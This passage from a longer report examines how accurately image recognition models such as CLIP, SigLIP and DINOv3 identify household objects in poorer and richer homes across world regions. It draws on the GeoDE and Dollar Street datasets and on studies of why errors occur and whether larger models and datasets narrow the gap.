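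For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid people around the world to take new photographs. They found more than 4,500 contributors through Appen, a company that recruits people online for small paid tasks, and collected 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object at $1.08 per image. The images are spread roughly evenly over six regions, and three or four countries supplied most of the images in each region.

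Contributors had to photograph one object at a time, in good light, with nothing in front of it. The object had to fill at least a quarter of the frame, and blurred or filtered pictures were not allowed. Appen's staff checked every image by hand.

The team used the collection to test an early version of CLIP and a classifier they had trained on the matching ImageNet categories. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model named correctly.

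| Region | Main countries | ImageNet classifier | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Italy, Romania, Spain, United Kingdom | 69.9 | 85.8 |
| Americas | Argentina, Colombia, Mexico | 68.6 | 84.4 |
| West Asia | Saudi Arabia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| East Asia | China, Japan, South Korea | 63.3 | 79.9 |
| Africa | Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa | 62.7 | 78.7 |

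Both models did best on Europe and worst on Africa, which agrees with the 2019 audit, but the gap between the two regions is only about 7 points. In GeoDE, "Americas" means Central and South America, so the dataset can't be used for a direct comparison with the United States.

The order of the regions doesn't follow national wealth. Both models did nearly as badly in East Asia as in Africa, and worse than in Southeast Asia, even though two of East Asia's three main countries, Japan and South Korea, are rich. This suggests that location matters apart from income, which the 2019 audit could not establish. The evidence is indirect because GeoDE does not record income, so nobody can check whether the contributors in Japan were better off than those in Indonesia.

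Accuracy on individual objects again varied more across regions than average accuracy did. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas but 67% in East Asia. It recognised more than 88% of European fences, but 60% of African and 59% of Southeast Asian ones. To see whether chance could explain such differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues split each object's photographs into six random groups, repeated this 500 times and measured how much accuracy varied between the groups. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one region fell outside the range that random splits normally produced. A few objects would do so by chance, so the team also applied a much stricter threshold, which 21 objects still passed.

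### Why the gap is smaller in GeoDE

Richards and colleagues ran the same models on Dollar Street and GeoDE, which separates the effect of the test from the effect of the model. Their models included ResNets, the family of classifiers that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues fine-tuned. Counting only each model's first answer, the average gap between the best and worst regions was 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE, so the choice of photographs alone made the gap almost three times as large.

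GeoDE's rule that contributors photograph a well-lit object alone in the foreground probably accounts for some of this. Such an object is easier to recognise than one in a crowded room, and the rule may help most in homes that are dark or cramped. Also, half of the 40 categories are outdoor things, such as trees, buses and road signs, which may vary less with household income than kitchens do.

The two collections also reached different people. GeoDE's contributors had registered with an online work platform and took the pictures with its mobile app. Dollar Street's photographers visited families in person, including some with no internet access and incomes as low as $27 a month. GeoDE probably includes few such homes.

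The dataset's definition of a stove may exclude those used in poor households. The first contributors sent too few pictures of stoves, so the team clarified that a stove meant "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". A contributor who followed this definition would not have photographed a charcoal burner or a wood fire.

No one has measured how much each of these differences contributes. GeoDE may better indicate how well recognition works on clear photographs taken by smartphone owners in cities such as Lagos or Manila. For homes with less than $50 a month, the evidence comes from Dollar Street, which covers few families and sometimes has puzzling labels. The table compares the main results.

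| Study | Photographs | What counted as correct | Homes compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVries and colleagues | Dollar Street, 264 homes | Any of five answers, judged by people | Under $50 and above $3,500 | About 10 |
| DeVries and colleagues | Dollar Street, 264 homes | Any of five answers, judged by people | Somalia or Burkina Faso and United States | About 15–20 |
| Goyal and colleagues | Dollar Street, 289 homes | Any of five answers, matched to categories | $27–90 and above $1,700 | About 25 |
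| Goyal and colleagues | Dollar Street, 289 homes | Any of five answers, matched to categories | Africa and Europe | About 20 |
| Gaviria Rojas and colleagues | Dollar Street, 404 homes | Any of five answers, matched to categories | $27–200 and above $1,998 | 39 |
| Richards and colleagues (ResNets) | Dollar Street, 2022 release | First answer only | Worst and best regions | 14.5 |
| Richards and colleagues (ResNets) | GeoDE | First answer only | Worst and best regions | 5.0 |
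| Ramaswamy and colleagues | GeoDE | First answer only | Africa and Europe | About 7 |

Every study found lower accuracy in the poorer or African homes, whichever models and scoring rules it used. The size of the gap depends so much on those choices that a figure such as "10%" means little without them. Six of the table's eight rows come from versions of the same collection, Dollar Street, so they are not independent confirmations. GeoDE, the only other collection in the table, has the smallest gaps.

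### How an average can hide the gap

Developers usually report a single accuracy figure for a whole test set, and a large gap between groups of homes can have almost no effect on it. Suppose that 95% of the test images come from homes where a system is right 90% of the time, and 5% come from homes where it is right 60% of the time. The overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. A reader would think the system works well, and couldn't tell from this figure that it is wrong four times as often for the second group as for the first.

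The average score can also rise more from a change that widens the gap than from one that closes it. Raising the second group from 60% to 90% would close the gap completely but lift the average by only 1.5 points, to 90%. Raising the first group from 90% to 92% and leaving the second at 60% would lift the average to 90.4%, but widen the gap from 30 points to 32.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using equal numbers of images from each group or by reporting a separate score for each group. Richards and colleagues recommend publishing the largest difference between any two regions alongside the average score. But researchers can do this only when they know where the photographs came from, which ImageNet does not record.

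Recent tests still show this kind of uneven improvement. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well models will handle unfamiliar pictures, and includes a test on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs from homes with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841. The models that its method rated highest were more accurate for all income groups, but they gained more on the higher-income homes.

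## Why does a common object go unrecognised?

DeVries and colleagues examined the mistakes recognition systems made in their 2019 audit and suggested two reasons. Some objects, such as soap, look different across countries and incomes, and some appear in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They based both reasons on example photographs and did not measure the effect of either. Poor light and blocked views may also contribute, and sometimes the label is the problem, because Dollar Street may label a clay pot as a refrigerator. One photograph can have all four problems, which makes it hard to tell how much each adds to the gap between richer and poorer homes.

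### Comparing each photograph with three typical ones

The most detailed attempt to tell the causes apart is a 2023 Meta paper by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*. Annotators marked what was unusual about some 14,000 Dollar Street photographs. It is hard to say what is distinctive about a single picture of a sofa, so they compared each photograph with three typical pictures of the same class and ticked any of 16 factors on which it differed, such as colour, texture, shape, pose, background, lighting, object size, and whether something blocked the view. They ticked 3.2 factors per photograph on average. There were 12 annotators from Indonesia according to the main text, but 10 from South-East Asia according to the appendix.

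The team used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet to choose most of the typical pictures. For each class, they took the three Dollar Street photographs that the classifier had named correctly with the most confidence, and picked pictures by hand only if it had named none correctly. A "typical" sofa is therefore one that resembles ImageNet's sofas. Since ImageNet's photographs come mostly from North America and Europe, many of the typical pictures probably show richer homes. Comparing objects with these pictures suits a study of why such classifiers fail, but the marks don't measure how far a sofa differs from most sofas in the world.

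The team then tested a version of CLIP whose accuracy@5 was 92.6% for high-income homes and 66.9% for low-income ones. They calculated an error ratio for each factor by subtracting its share of all photographs from its share of the errors, then dividing the result by its share of all photographs. If annotators marked darkness on 5% of all photographs and on 10% of those that CLIP got wrong, the ratio would be (10 − 5) / 5 = +1. A ratio of zero means the factor is as common among errors as among all photographs. The table gives the highest ratios Gustafson and colleagues report for each group of homes.

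| Homes | Factors most over-represented among CLIP's errors |
|---|---|
| All | Texture +0.88, blocked view +0.76, small object +0.73 |
| Low income | Texture +1.7, blocked view +1.2, darkness +0.9 |
| High income | Small object +2.8 |
| Africa | Texture +1.6, blocked view +0.9, darkness +0.8 |
| The Americas | Small object +1.2, several objects +0.3 |
| Europe | Small object +2.8, several objects +0.7 |

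Africa resembles the low-income group and Europe the high-income group, partly because they contain many of the same homes.

### The object looks different

Among the African sofas that CLIP failed to recognise, unusual texture had an error ratio of +7.2, the highest for any class in the team's regional results. For pictures of shaving in Africa, shape had a ratio of +5.8.

Texture was also the factor whose frequency differed most with income. Annotators marked it on 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. Most other factors were about equally common at all income levels.

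Roofs, ceilings, nappies and radios differed most between poor and rich homes, while pens and phones hardly differed. Gustafson and colleagues found that accuracy dropped about three times as much for the quarter of object classes that differed most across incomes as for the quarter that differed least. This is the best evidence that differences in the pictures matter, because it draws on every factor at once.

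The team doesn't specify whether the +1.7 for texture in poor homes compares errors there with all photographs or only with photographs from poor homes. The published numbers are much more consistent if the comparison is with all photographs, of which roughly 4.8% are marked for unusual texture. In that case, +1.7 means that about 13% of the errors in poor homes involve unusual texture, against 10.2% of all photographs from those homes. By this rough reconstruction, CLIP fails on about 42% of the poor-home photographs marked for texture and on 33% of poor-home photographs overall. Unusual texture seems to make errors more likely, but most of the +1.7 reflects how common it is in poor homes.

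The results for single classes are even less reliable. Texture is the leading factor for errors on African sofas, at +7.2, but it isn't among the top three for sofas in low-income homes, where pattern leads with only +0.5. More than half of Dollar Street's low-income photographs come from Africa, so a strong effect in one group should normally appear in the other. The +7.2 may be due to a handful of photographs.

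Gustafson and colleagues also checked whether classifiers do better on classes with more pictures in ImageNet. The correlation was weak, between 0.10 and 0.22 for the five models they could check. But this count doesn't show where the pictures came from, and a thousand photographs of sofas may include very few that look like a sofa in a poor Malawian home.

### The object is in an unfamiliar place

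Recognition systems use the whole picture, so an object's surroundings can help or mislead them. When a toothbrush stands in a cup beside a washbasin, the setting is a strong clue. In a home without a bathroom, the same toothbrush may lie on a window sill or hang from a wall, and the software has to rely on the brush's appearance.

A small clue can make a large difference to the probabilities CLIP assigns because of how it calculates them. According to the code page for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model multiplies the similarity between the image and each candidate name by 100 to give a score. It then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100% using a standard formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

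Here is an invented example with only two candidate names. A bar of soap on a plate has a similarity of 0.24 to "soap" and 0.27 to "cheese". Multiplied by 100, these become 24 and 27:

probability of "cheese" = e²⁷ / (e²⁴ + e²⁷) = e³ / (1 + e³) ≈ 20.1 / 21.1 ≈ 95%

Now suppose that a washbasin is also in view and raises the similarity to "soap" from 0.24 to 0.29, while "cheese" stays at 0.27. The scores are now 29 and 27:

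probability of "soap" = e²⁹ / (e²⁹ + e²⁷) = e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 7.4 / 8.4 ≈ 88%

The soap hasn't changed, but a shift of 0.05 in one similarity score has turned a confident wrong answer into a fairly confident right one. The model is this sensitive because it multiplies the similarities by 100. Without that step, the same similarities would give about 51% for "cheese" in the first case and 50.5% for "soap" in the second.

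Real scores can be just as close. In an OpenAI demonstration with 100 candidate names, CLIP gives one picture a 65.3% probability of being a "snake" and a 12.3% probability of being a "turtle". By the formula, the two similarity scores differ by only about 0.017.

The percentages describe how the listed names compare with one another, not the chance that an answer is right. A high figure may only mean that the other names fit even worse. If "soap" comes second behind "cheese", the result counts as a success under accuracy@5, but an app that announces only the top answer would say "cheese".

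There is less direct evidence about place than about texture. Gustafson and colleagues found that errors on African bathrooms and showers were disproportionately common among photographs with unusual backgrounds, with ratios of +1.1 and +1.2. But a room's background is much of what the software has to recognise, so these results are weak evidence about toothbrushes, for which the team gives no such figure.

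Background is also missing from the top of the general ranking, but it could still matter. Ranking by error ratio favours rare factors because the ratio cannot rise far for a common one, and background was among the three factors that annotators marked most often at every income level. If half of all photographs had an unusual background, the ratio couldn't exceed +1 even if every misidentified photograph had one. Texture, marked in about 5% of photographs, could in theory reach +19.

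### The photograph is dark, cluttered or partly blocked

Gustafson and colleagues illustrate this problem with dish brushes. If a brush lies half under a pan, part of its outline is hidden, and in a dim kitchen its bristles may blend into the shadows behind them. The software then has less visual information to use, even if it has processed many images of that kind of brush.

Blocked views and darkness were both over-represented among CLIP's errors in low-income homes. Annotators marked these factors about equally often across income groups, so the errors are hard to explain by photographs from poor homes being darker or more obstructed. Darkness may cause more errors when the object already looks unusual, because the software has fewer other clues, but nobody has tested this.

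Clutter seems to be more of a problem in Europe and the Americas, where pictures with several objects were over-represented among errors, than in Africa, where clutter was not one of the leading factors. In high-income homes, the factor most over-represented among CLIP's errors was an object that looked small in the frame. The ratio was high (+2.8), but it may be based on a modest number of pictures because CLIP made few errors in those homes.

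Low resolution is an unlikely explanation. Accuracy had almost no correlation with an image's dots per inch for any model tested, including CLIP (−0.035). Dots per inch is a narrow measure of image quality, though, because a high-resolution photo can still be poorly lit. The fine-tuning experiment by Gaviria Rojas and colleagues is stronger evidence that the photographs alone don't explain the failures.

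### What would show cause and effect

Gustafson and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis, which records the features that accompany errors, is "inherently not causal". For example, a photograph marked for unusual texture may also show a home-made object that has no ImageNet category, and the missing category could be the reason for the error. The 16 factors in the analysis are only weakly correlated with one another, and the highest correlation, between colour and pattern, is 0.19. But annotators could mark only those 16, so the analysis can't separate their effects from those of anything else that accompanies poverty.

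An experiment would change one thing and keep the rest the same. Researchers could photograph the same dish brush in the same kitchen with a lamp on and off, or the same toothbrush beside a washbasin and on a window sill. They could cover one chair in several fabrics, or cut a bar of soap out of one picture and paste it into others. Repeating these tests in many homes would show how much each change lowers accuracy. Combined with a count of how often each condition occurs in poor and rich homes, the results would also show how much of the accuracy gap each condition explains.

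The team ran one test that goes beyond associations. They compared two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard one and one trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. With the second classifier, Accuracy@5 across all photographs rose from 32.2% to 33.0%. On photographs marked for texture, it rose from 25.2% to 29.3% in low-income homes, from 18.6% to 21.6% in Africa and from 24.4% to 25.0% in Asia.

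This suggests that reliance on texture causes only a few of the errors. Annotators marked texture on about a tenth of the photographs from low-income homes, so a gain of 4.1 points on those photographs would raise accuracy across all low-income homes by only about 0.4 points. Gustafson and colleagues don't report the change for high-income homes, so their figures don't show whether the gap narrowed.

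*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes another possible fix: a different design for CLIP's image component. The team compared two designs on photographs in which the object looked unusually large. One got 80.4% right and the other 73.9%, and the gap between rich and poor homes was 15% smaller with the more accurate design. There were only about 50 such photographs, so the difference in accuracy comes to about three pictures. The team called the finding preliminary and left it out of the final version.

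All the models tested had similar weaknesses. Whatever a model's design or training method, texture, blocked views and shape were among the factors most over-represented in its errors.

### The category does not fit

The other three causes explain why software gives wrong answers, but it is less clear that its answers for Dollar Street's "refrigerators" are wrong. The collection labels objects by function, so these can be clay pots or cooler boxes. A system that answers "pot" for a clay pot has described it accurately but still scores zero, unless another of its five answers matches the label.

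The set-up of a test can make this failure almost unavoidable. Gustafson and colleagues had CLIP choose from Dollar Street's own class names, which include "cooking pots". When a clay pot is labelled "refrigerators", a model that recognises pots well is likely to choose "cooking pots" instead. Better training on pictures of clay pots could even lower its score.

The people who annotated the 16 factors also disagreed with the labels on 2,476 photographs, or 18.1% of those in the study. The team suspected that the Indonesian annotators might not know how people in other regions use the words, so they asked a second group about the disputed photographs. This group had 79 people from six countries according to the main text, but 44 from five according to the appendix.

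People from the region where a photograph was taken rejected the label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere. If unfamiliarity were the problem, people from the region should have rejected it less often. The result gives no sign that local people call a pot a "refrigerator", though each region covers a whole continent, so a Nigerian might have judged a kitchen in Burundi.

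Disagreement varied widely by class. In this second round, people rejected 88.4% of the disputed "toilet paper" labels, 83.5% of "refrigerators" and 79.3% of "toothbrushes", but only 10.0% of "medication". They instead suggested names such as "clay pots" and "cooler" for refrigerators, "bucket" for toilet paper and "stick" for toothbrushes.

Disputed labels complicate the evidence on appearance. Toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks are among both the ten classes with the most disputed labels and the ten with the widest accuracy gaps between income groups. For toilet paper in poor homes, texture and shape had high error ratios of +3.3 and +2.7. But if a photograph labelled "toilet paper" shows a bucket of water, an annotator will mark its shape and texture as different from those of a paper roll, and the software will fail to answer "toilet paper". Better recognition of unusual toilet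 paper would not help. Some apparent recognition failures are therefore disagreements about an object's name, though no study has worked out how many.

Whether "pot" is wrong depends on what the person wants to know. It answers "What is this?" well, but it doesn't help much with "Where does the family keep its milk?" Someone who knows the kitchen may need only the name, while a visitor might find "a clay pot that may be used to keep food cool" more useful. "Refrigerator" on its own would mislead both, because it suggests a door, a plug and a steady temperature.

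### Labelling by function

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes consistently labelling objects by their affordances, meaning what they allow a person to do. A bed, a Malawian straw mat and a charpai (a woven bed used in Nepal) all provide a place to sleep, so a label that describes this function fits all three.

The team used the language model GPT-4o to write a functional label for each of 270 Dollar Street topics, after leaving out 21 subjective ones. "Bed", for example, became "object that provides a place to sleep". They kept the name of the particular object as a separate label, so a photograph can have both "straw mat" and its function as labels. They found these names by having one model describe each picture and another pick out the object that matched the function, then corrected 1,458 of the names by hand.

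To check the functional labels, the researchers asked 21 people, three each in China, India, Ethiopia, Nigeria, the United States, Romania and Russia, whether each label described its photograph. Each country's set had 30 photographs. The participants said yes 90% of the time on average, from 86.7% in Nigeria to 96.7% in Romania. The rate is high, but broad descriptions are easy to accept. "Provides a means to clean oneself", for example, fits both toilet paper and soap.

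The team then compared ordinary topic names with functional labels as search terms. For each topic, CLIP ranked all the photographs by how well they matched the text. If a topic had 100 photographs, the team measured recall as the share of them that appeared in the top 100 results. With functional labels, the gap in recall between the richer and poorer halves of the collection shrank by a median of 6 percentage points for CLIP, and by 11 points for SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language model.

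The functional searches found photographs that the topic names had missed, including stoves, couches and water sources from poor homes, but total recall fell. CLIP tends to match single nouns, so a search for an object that cleans dishes returned plates and cutlery, and the description of toilet paper returned cleaning equipment. A gap can narrow because results for poorer homes improve or because results for richer homes get worse, and the median of 6 points doesn't show which happened.

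Combining an object's name with its function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", raised recall markedly in the lower income groups and reduced it slightly in the higher ones. CLIP's average matching scores also became almost the same at every income level.

In these tests, the software was given text and had to find matching pictures. An app that names objects starts with a picture and has to choose the text, which may make it harder to label an object by its function. For example, the atlas includes two photographs of charcoal, one from a home in Malawi where the family cleans their teeth with it, and one from a home in Togo where it is cooking fuel. The pictures may not contain enough information to tell these uses apart.

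Nwatu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to estimate how often Dollar Street's topic and the object in the picture have different names. They found a mismatch for 38.25% of photographs, averaged across topics, which is about twice the share that Gustafson's first annotators disputed. The studies covered different sets of photographs, and a language model that treats "stove" and "charcoal" as a mismatch may be stricter than a person asked whether "stove" is acceptable.

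Many of the specific names are missing from other datasets' lists of labels. The team took the 100 objects that appeared least often in their atlas and looked for them in the label lists of seven other datasets. Open Images had 61 of them, the ImageNet contest's 1,000 categories included 8, COCO had 2 and GeoDE had none. Thirty-four were in none of the seven, including the clay pot, charcoal stove, jerrycan and charpai, but also the electric heater and shaving foam, which don't indicate poverty. Some of the missing objects may still appear in these datasets under broader names, as when a charcoal stove is labelled simply "stove".

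### Different people mention different things

Even people who share a language rarely agree on a single name for an object. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (2024) describes ManyNames, an English dataset in which about 35 people named each of 25,000 objects in photographs. More than 90% of the objects received more than one name, with an average of 5.7 names per object. A test that accepts only one name will therefore reject some ordinary answers, wherever the picture comes from.

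Speakers of different languages also differ in which objects they mention when describing a picture. Ye, Santy and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, compared descriptions of the same 3,600 pictures in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They translated everything into English and listed the objects in each description. On average, any two languages had only 63.1% of these objects in common. Sets of captions in several languages covered 46% more objects than sets in a single language. Individual taste alone would not explain this gap, because it would also vary among captions in the same language.

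Berger and Ponti (2024), in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions*, compared descriptions of the same pictures in 31 languages. In every language, speakers usually mentioned people, animals and food, and rarely mentioned bags, clocks or jewellery. Descriptions tended to be more alike in languages from nearby places, though the correlation was weak (0.34). Most languages had only two annotators, so an apparent cultural habit could be particular to those two people.

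Berger and Ponti had far more data for English and Japanese. They used the roughly 120,000 photographs in COCO, for which about 2,100 Japanese annotators had written new captions. When a picture contained kitchen utensils, English captions mentioned them 1.43 times as often as Japanese captions did. For furniture, the ratio was 1.39. Japanese captions mentioned clothing about twice as often as English ones. The two groups of annotators had somewhat different instructions, which may explain part of these differences, but clothing also stood out in the smaller collection, where the instructions were the same.

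If captions in one language often leave out the pots and the furniture, a vision-language model trained on them has fewer chances to learn what those objects are called. Ye and colleagues found that models trained further on captions from one language did best when tested on captions from that language. A model trained on translated Japanese captions scored 0.27 on an overlap measure against other Japanese captions and 0.23 against English ones. The same model can therefore look better or worse depending on which captions it is compared with.

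This is consistent with the finding that people from different regions rejected Dollar Street's labels at similar rates. Gustafson's annotators judged a name they were given, while the caption writers chose what to mention. People may agree that a pot should not be labelled a refrigerator but differ on whether to mention the pot in a caption.

The caption studies offer little evidence about the places where recognition is worst. Ye and colleagues included no language spoken mainly in Africa or South Asia. Berger and Ponti included Hindi but left out Bengali, Telugu and Swahili because they did not trust automatic translation from those languages.

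## Have larger models and datasets closed the gap?

Recognition in poor homes has improved since the 2019 audit, but the gap between poor and rich homes has shrunk much less, and in some comparisons it has not shrunk at all. If accuracy rises from 30% to 40% in poor homes and from 60% to 70% in rich ones, for example, the gap is still 30 points. The published results broken down by household income seem to stop at image models from 2025, and don't cover the chatbots on sale today.

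### CLIP's results by income

CLIP learned from about 300 times as many images as a standard ImageNet classifier, so it was an early test of whether more data would be enough. *Bridging the Digital Divide*, a University of Michigan study, split the Dollar Street photographs into four income groups of about equal size and used CLIP to search them by topic. A photograph counted as found if it was among the top matches for its topic. In the poorest group, with incomes up to $195 a month, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs.

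For toilet paper, CLIP found 7.3% of the photographs from the poorest group, 36.7% and 69.9% from the two middle groups, and 86.5% from the richest. Some of the photographs labeled toilet paper show grass, leaves, newspaper or water, so the label accounts for part of this difference. But 137 of the 199 topics with photographs from all four groups showed a similar trend.

CLIP would misname objects less often than the 86.5% figure implies. A search ranks all the photographs together, so a picture from a poor home counts as missed if enough pictures from richer homes match the word better. When Gustafson and colleagues tested a version of CLIP on one photograph at a time and allowed it five names for each, it gave a correct name for 66.9% of those from low-income homes.

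Larger versions of CLIP had the same weakness. The Michigan team compared three, and in each the average match between a photograph and its topic was lowest for the poorest group. The match improved with income up to the group with about $700 to $2,000 a month, but was no better for homes above $2,000. This suggests that the problem is mainly one of low incomes rather than a steady advantage for the very rich.

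### What progress on ImageNet did elsewhere

Richards and colleagues examined whether years of progress on ImageNet had improved recognition in other parts of the world. They collected 98 models, from early classifiers to versions of CLIP trained on 2 billion image-text pairs, and plotted each model's accuracy on other tests against its accuracy on ImageNet. Each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about half a point more on Dollar Street, compared with an average of 1.44 points more on three standard tests of unfamiliar pictures, which use sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual poses and settings.

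Across models, accuracy on Dollar Street's African photographs rose with ImageNet score, but accuracy on the European photographs rose almost twice as fast. Richards and colleagues report that the gap between the two regions more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

The tripling is less serious than it sounds, because a very weak model is wrong about most photographs from everywhere, which leaves little room for a gap. The ResNets are a better starting point because they were already useful classifiers. Their average gap was 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, the collection of photographs commissioned by region, the gap was 5.0 points for the ResNets and 6.5 for the same CLIP model. In both comparisons, the gap grew slightly while average accuracy improved.

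The team also found that neither larger models nor models trained on more data had smaller gaps on Dollar Street. The averages suggested wider gaps, but the uncertainty was too large to establish a trend. The 98 models differ in design and training method, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of scale.

Dollar Street's confusing labels may also have made the measured progress smaller, especially for photographs from poor homes. A model can get much better at recognising toothbrushes and still be marked wrong on a photograph labelled "toothbrush" that shows a bare hand.

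### Training on captions from the whole world

Pouget and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a controlled experiment in which only the training data varied. They used SigLIP, a vision-language model that works much like CLIP. They trained one version only on image-caption pairs in English, a second on pairs from the whole web in their original languages, and a third on the same worldwide pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. Every model processed 10 billion pairs. The team trained each version three times from different random starting points to see how much results varied by chance.

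The table gives the average percentage each version got right. In the landmark test, the model has to name 884 landmarks in 84 countries. In the COCO test, it has to find the right caption for a photograph.

| Test | English captions only | Worldwide, original captions | Worldwide, translated captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
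| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO captions | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The worldwide data with translated captions gave better results on the first three tests and worse results on the last two, ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from Western countries. A developer who looked only at those two would therefore choose the English-only model. In one example, that model misidentified the Milad Tower in Iran as the CN Tower in Canada, while a model trained on worldwide data identified it correctly.

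Accuracy on Dollar Street rose by only 1.4 points on average, but it rose more for poorer homes. The English-only models were right for 29.9% of photographs from homes with up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those from homes above $1,998, a gap of 32.5 points. With worldwide data and translated captions, the gap was 27.4 points. Accuracy rose on photographs from Africa and South America and fell on those from North America and Europe, so part of the narrowing may have come from losses in richer homes.

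Both the pictures and the translation of their captions seem to matter. With the original captions, the worldwide data hardly changed the Dollar Street average. The test used English names, so a model that learned about stoves from Bengali captions still had to connect what it learned with the English word. Translating the captions lets the model learn that connection during training.

The trade-off with Western tests depends partly on the order of training. When Pouget and colleagues trained models on worldwide data and then briefly on English pairs, the models could match or beat the English-only models on ImageNet and COCO and still do better on the more diverse tests. Models that started on English data remained behind on the diverse tests, even after further training on worldwide data.

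### A hundred times as many images

Even if photographs of poor homes are rare on the web, a large enough collection should contain many of them. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with 100 billion image-text pairs, ten times as many as in the largest previously reported dataset. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter by quality or language. They drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from the full collection, and trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each.

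Every model processed 100 billion picture-caption pairs in total, including repeats. Training went through the smallest subset about 100 times and the full collection once. The experiment therefore tests the value of more varied pictures and captions separately from that of longer training.

The following table compares results on Dollar Street for the smallest and largest datasets. The poorest homes have up to $200 a month, and the richest have more than $1,998. The gaps are the team's published figures, which can differ by a tenth of a point from gaps calculated from the rounded scores.

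| Model | Training pairs | Poorest homes (%) | Richest homes (%) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 billion | 29.4 | 62.0 | 32.5 |
| Small | 100 billion | 32.0 | 61.0 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 1 billion | 33.7 | 63.4 | 29.7 |
| Medium | 100 billion | 33.7 | 64.1 | 30.4 |
| Large | 1 billion | 32.3 | 64.5 | 32.2 |
| Large | 100 billion | 34.1 | 66.1 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the larger dataset reduces the disparity. On Dollar Street, only the small model's results support this, and about a quarter of the reduction came from lower accuracy in rich homes. Training the medium model on a hundred times as much data did not improve its accuracy in the poorest homes. The large model's accuracy rose by 1.8 points in the poorest homes and 1.6 in the richest, which left its gap almost unchanged.

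Some of these differences may be due to chance. When Pouget's team trained identical models from different starting points, the margin of error for the average Dollar Street score was between 0.3 and 0.7 points. The margin for a single income group should be wider, since each group contains only about a quarter of the photographs.

Making the model larger had no consistent effect on the gap either. With the full dataset, going from the small model to the large one added 2.1 points in the poorest homes and 5.1 in the richest, so the gap grew. With the 1-billion dataset, the gap stayed about the same.

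The results on GeoDE fit the team's conclusion better. With the full dataset, the gap between regions shrank slightly for all three models, falling from 3.6 to 2.7 points for the large model. The large model's accuracy on African photographs rose from 91.5% to 93.6%. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, and GeoDE probably includes few very poor homes.

### Guessing the country and naming the object

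Wang and colleagues also report that the extra data improved results on tests of "cultural diversity" more than on the usual Western tests. The gains were clearest on a task where the model sees up to ten example photographs from each place, then guesses where a new one was taken. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs raised the large model's accuracy at guessing the country of a Dollar Street photograph from 40.9% to 46.3%.

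The same increase in data improved object naming by only 1.2 points for the large model and 0.3 for the small one, and the medium model got 0.9 points worse. A model may learn that certain walls, floors or plug sockets are typical of Nigeria without learning what people there cook on. Better guesses about where a photo was taken show that the model has learned more visual detail from around the world, but they are weak evidence that it can name more of the objects in a kitchen.

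Accuracy in the poorest homes seems to have improved over a longer period. The seven classifiers that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested in 2022 averaged 18.0% in the poorest homes and 57.4% in the richest. On the same topics and almost the same income groups, the large model trained on 100 billion pairs scored 34.1% and 66.1%, so accuracy almost doubled in the poorest homes and the gap shrank by about 7 points. The comparison is rough because the seven classifiers included some very small ones and the two studies used different methods to choose answers.

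### SigLIP 2 and DINOv3

Two image models from 2025 can be compared with their predecessors. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes Google's successor to SigLIP. Google trained it on a mixture of English and multilingual data, using several new methods. In the version the paper uses as its main example, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, and the gap between income groups fell from 32.0 to 31.1 points, so accuracy in the poorest homes very probably rose too.

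In all eight pairs of old and new models with the same size and image resolution, the new model had the smaller gap, but by only 0.2 to 1.6 points. *SigLIP 2* describes the benefit as very minor or absent. The largest model had the best overall score, 57.2%, but still had a gap of 28.3 points. As in Wang's study, the models improved more at guessing the country than at naming the object. In the main example, the score for guessing the country rose from 18.8% to 26.8%.

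*DINOv3* (2025) presents a Meta model that learns from images without captions. To name objects, it needs a further step that connects what it has learned to labels. The paper tests the model's largest version with the household-based method that Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2022. This test has 94 kinds of object in 16,073 photographs from 289 homes, according to *DINOv2* (2023), the paper on the previous model.

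The next table shows the results for both models and for SEERv2, an earlier model that Meta trained on a geographically diverse set of images. All figures except the gaps are percentages.

| Model | Low income | High income | Income gap | Africa | Europe | Regional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 |
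| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 |

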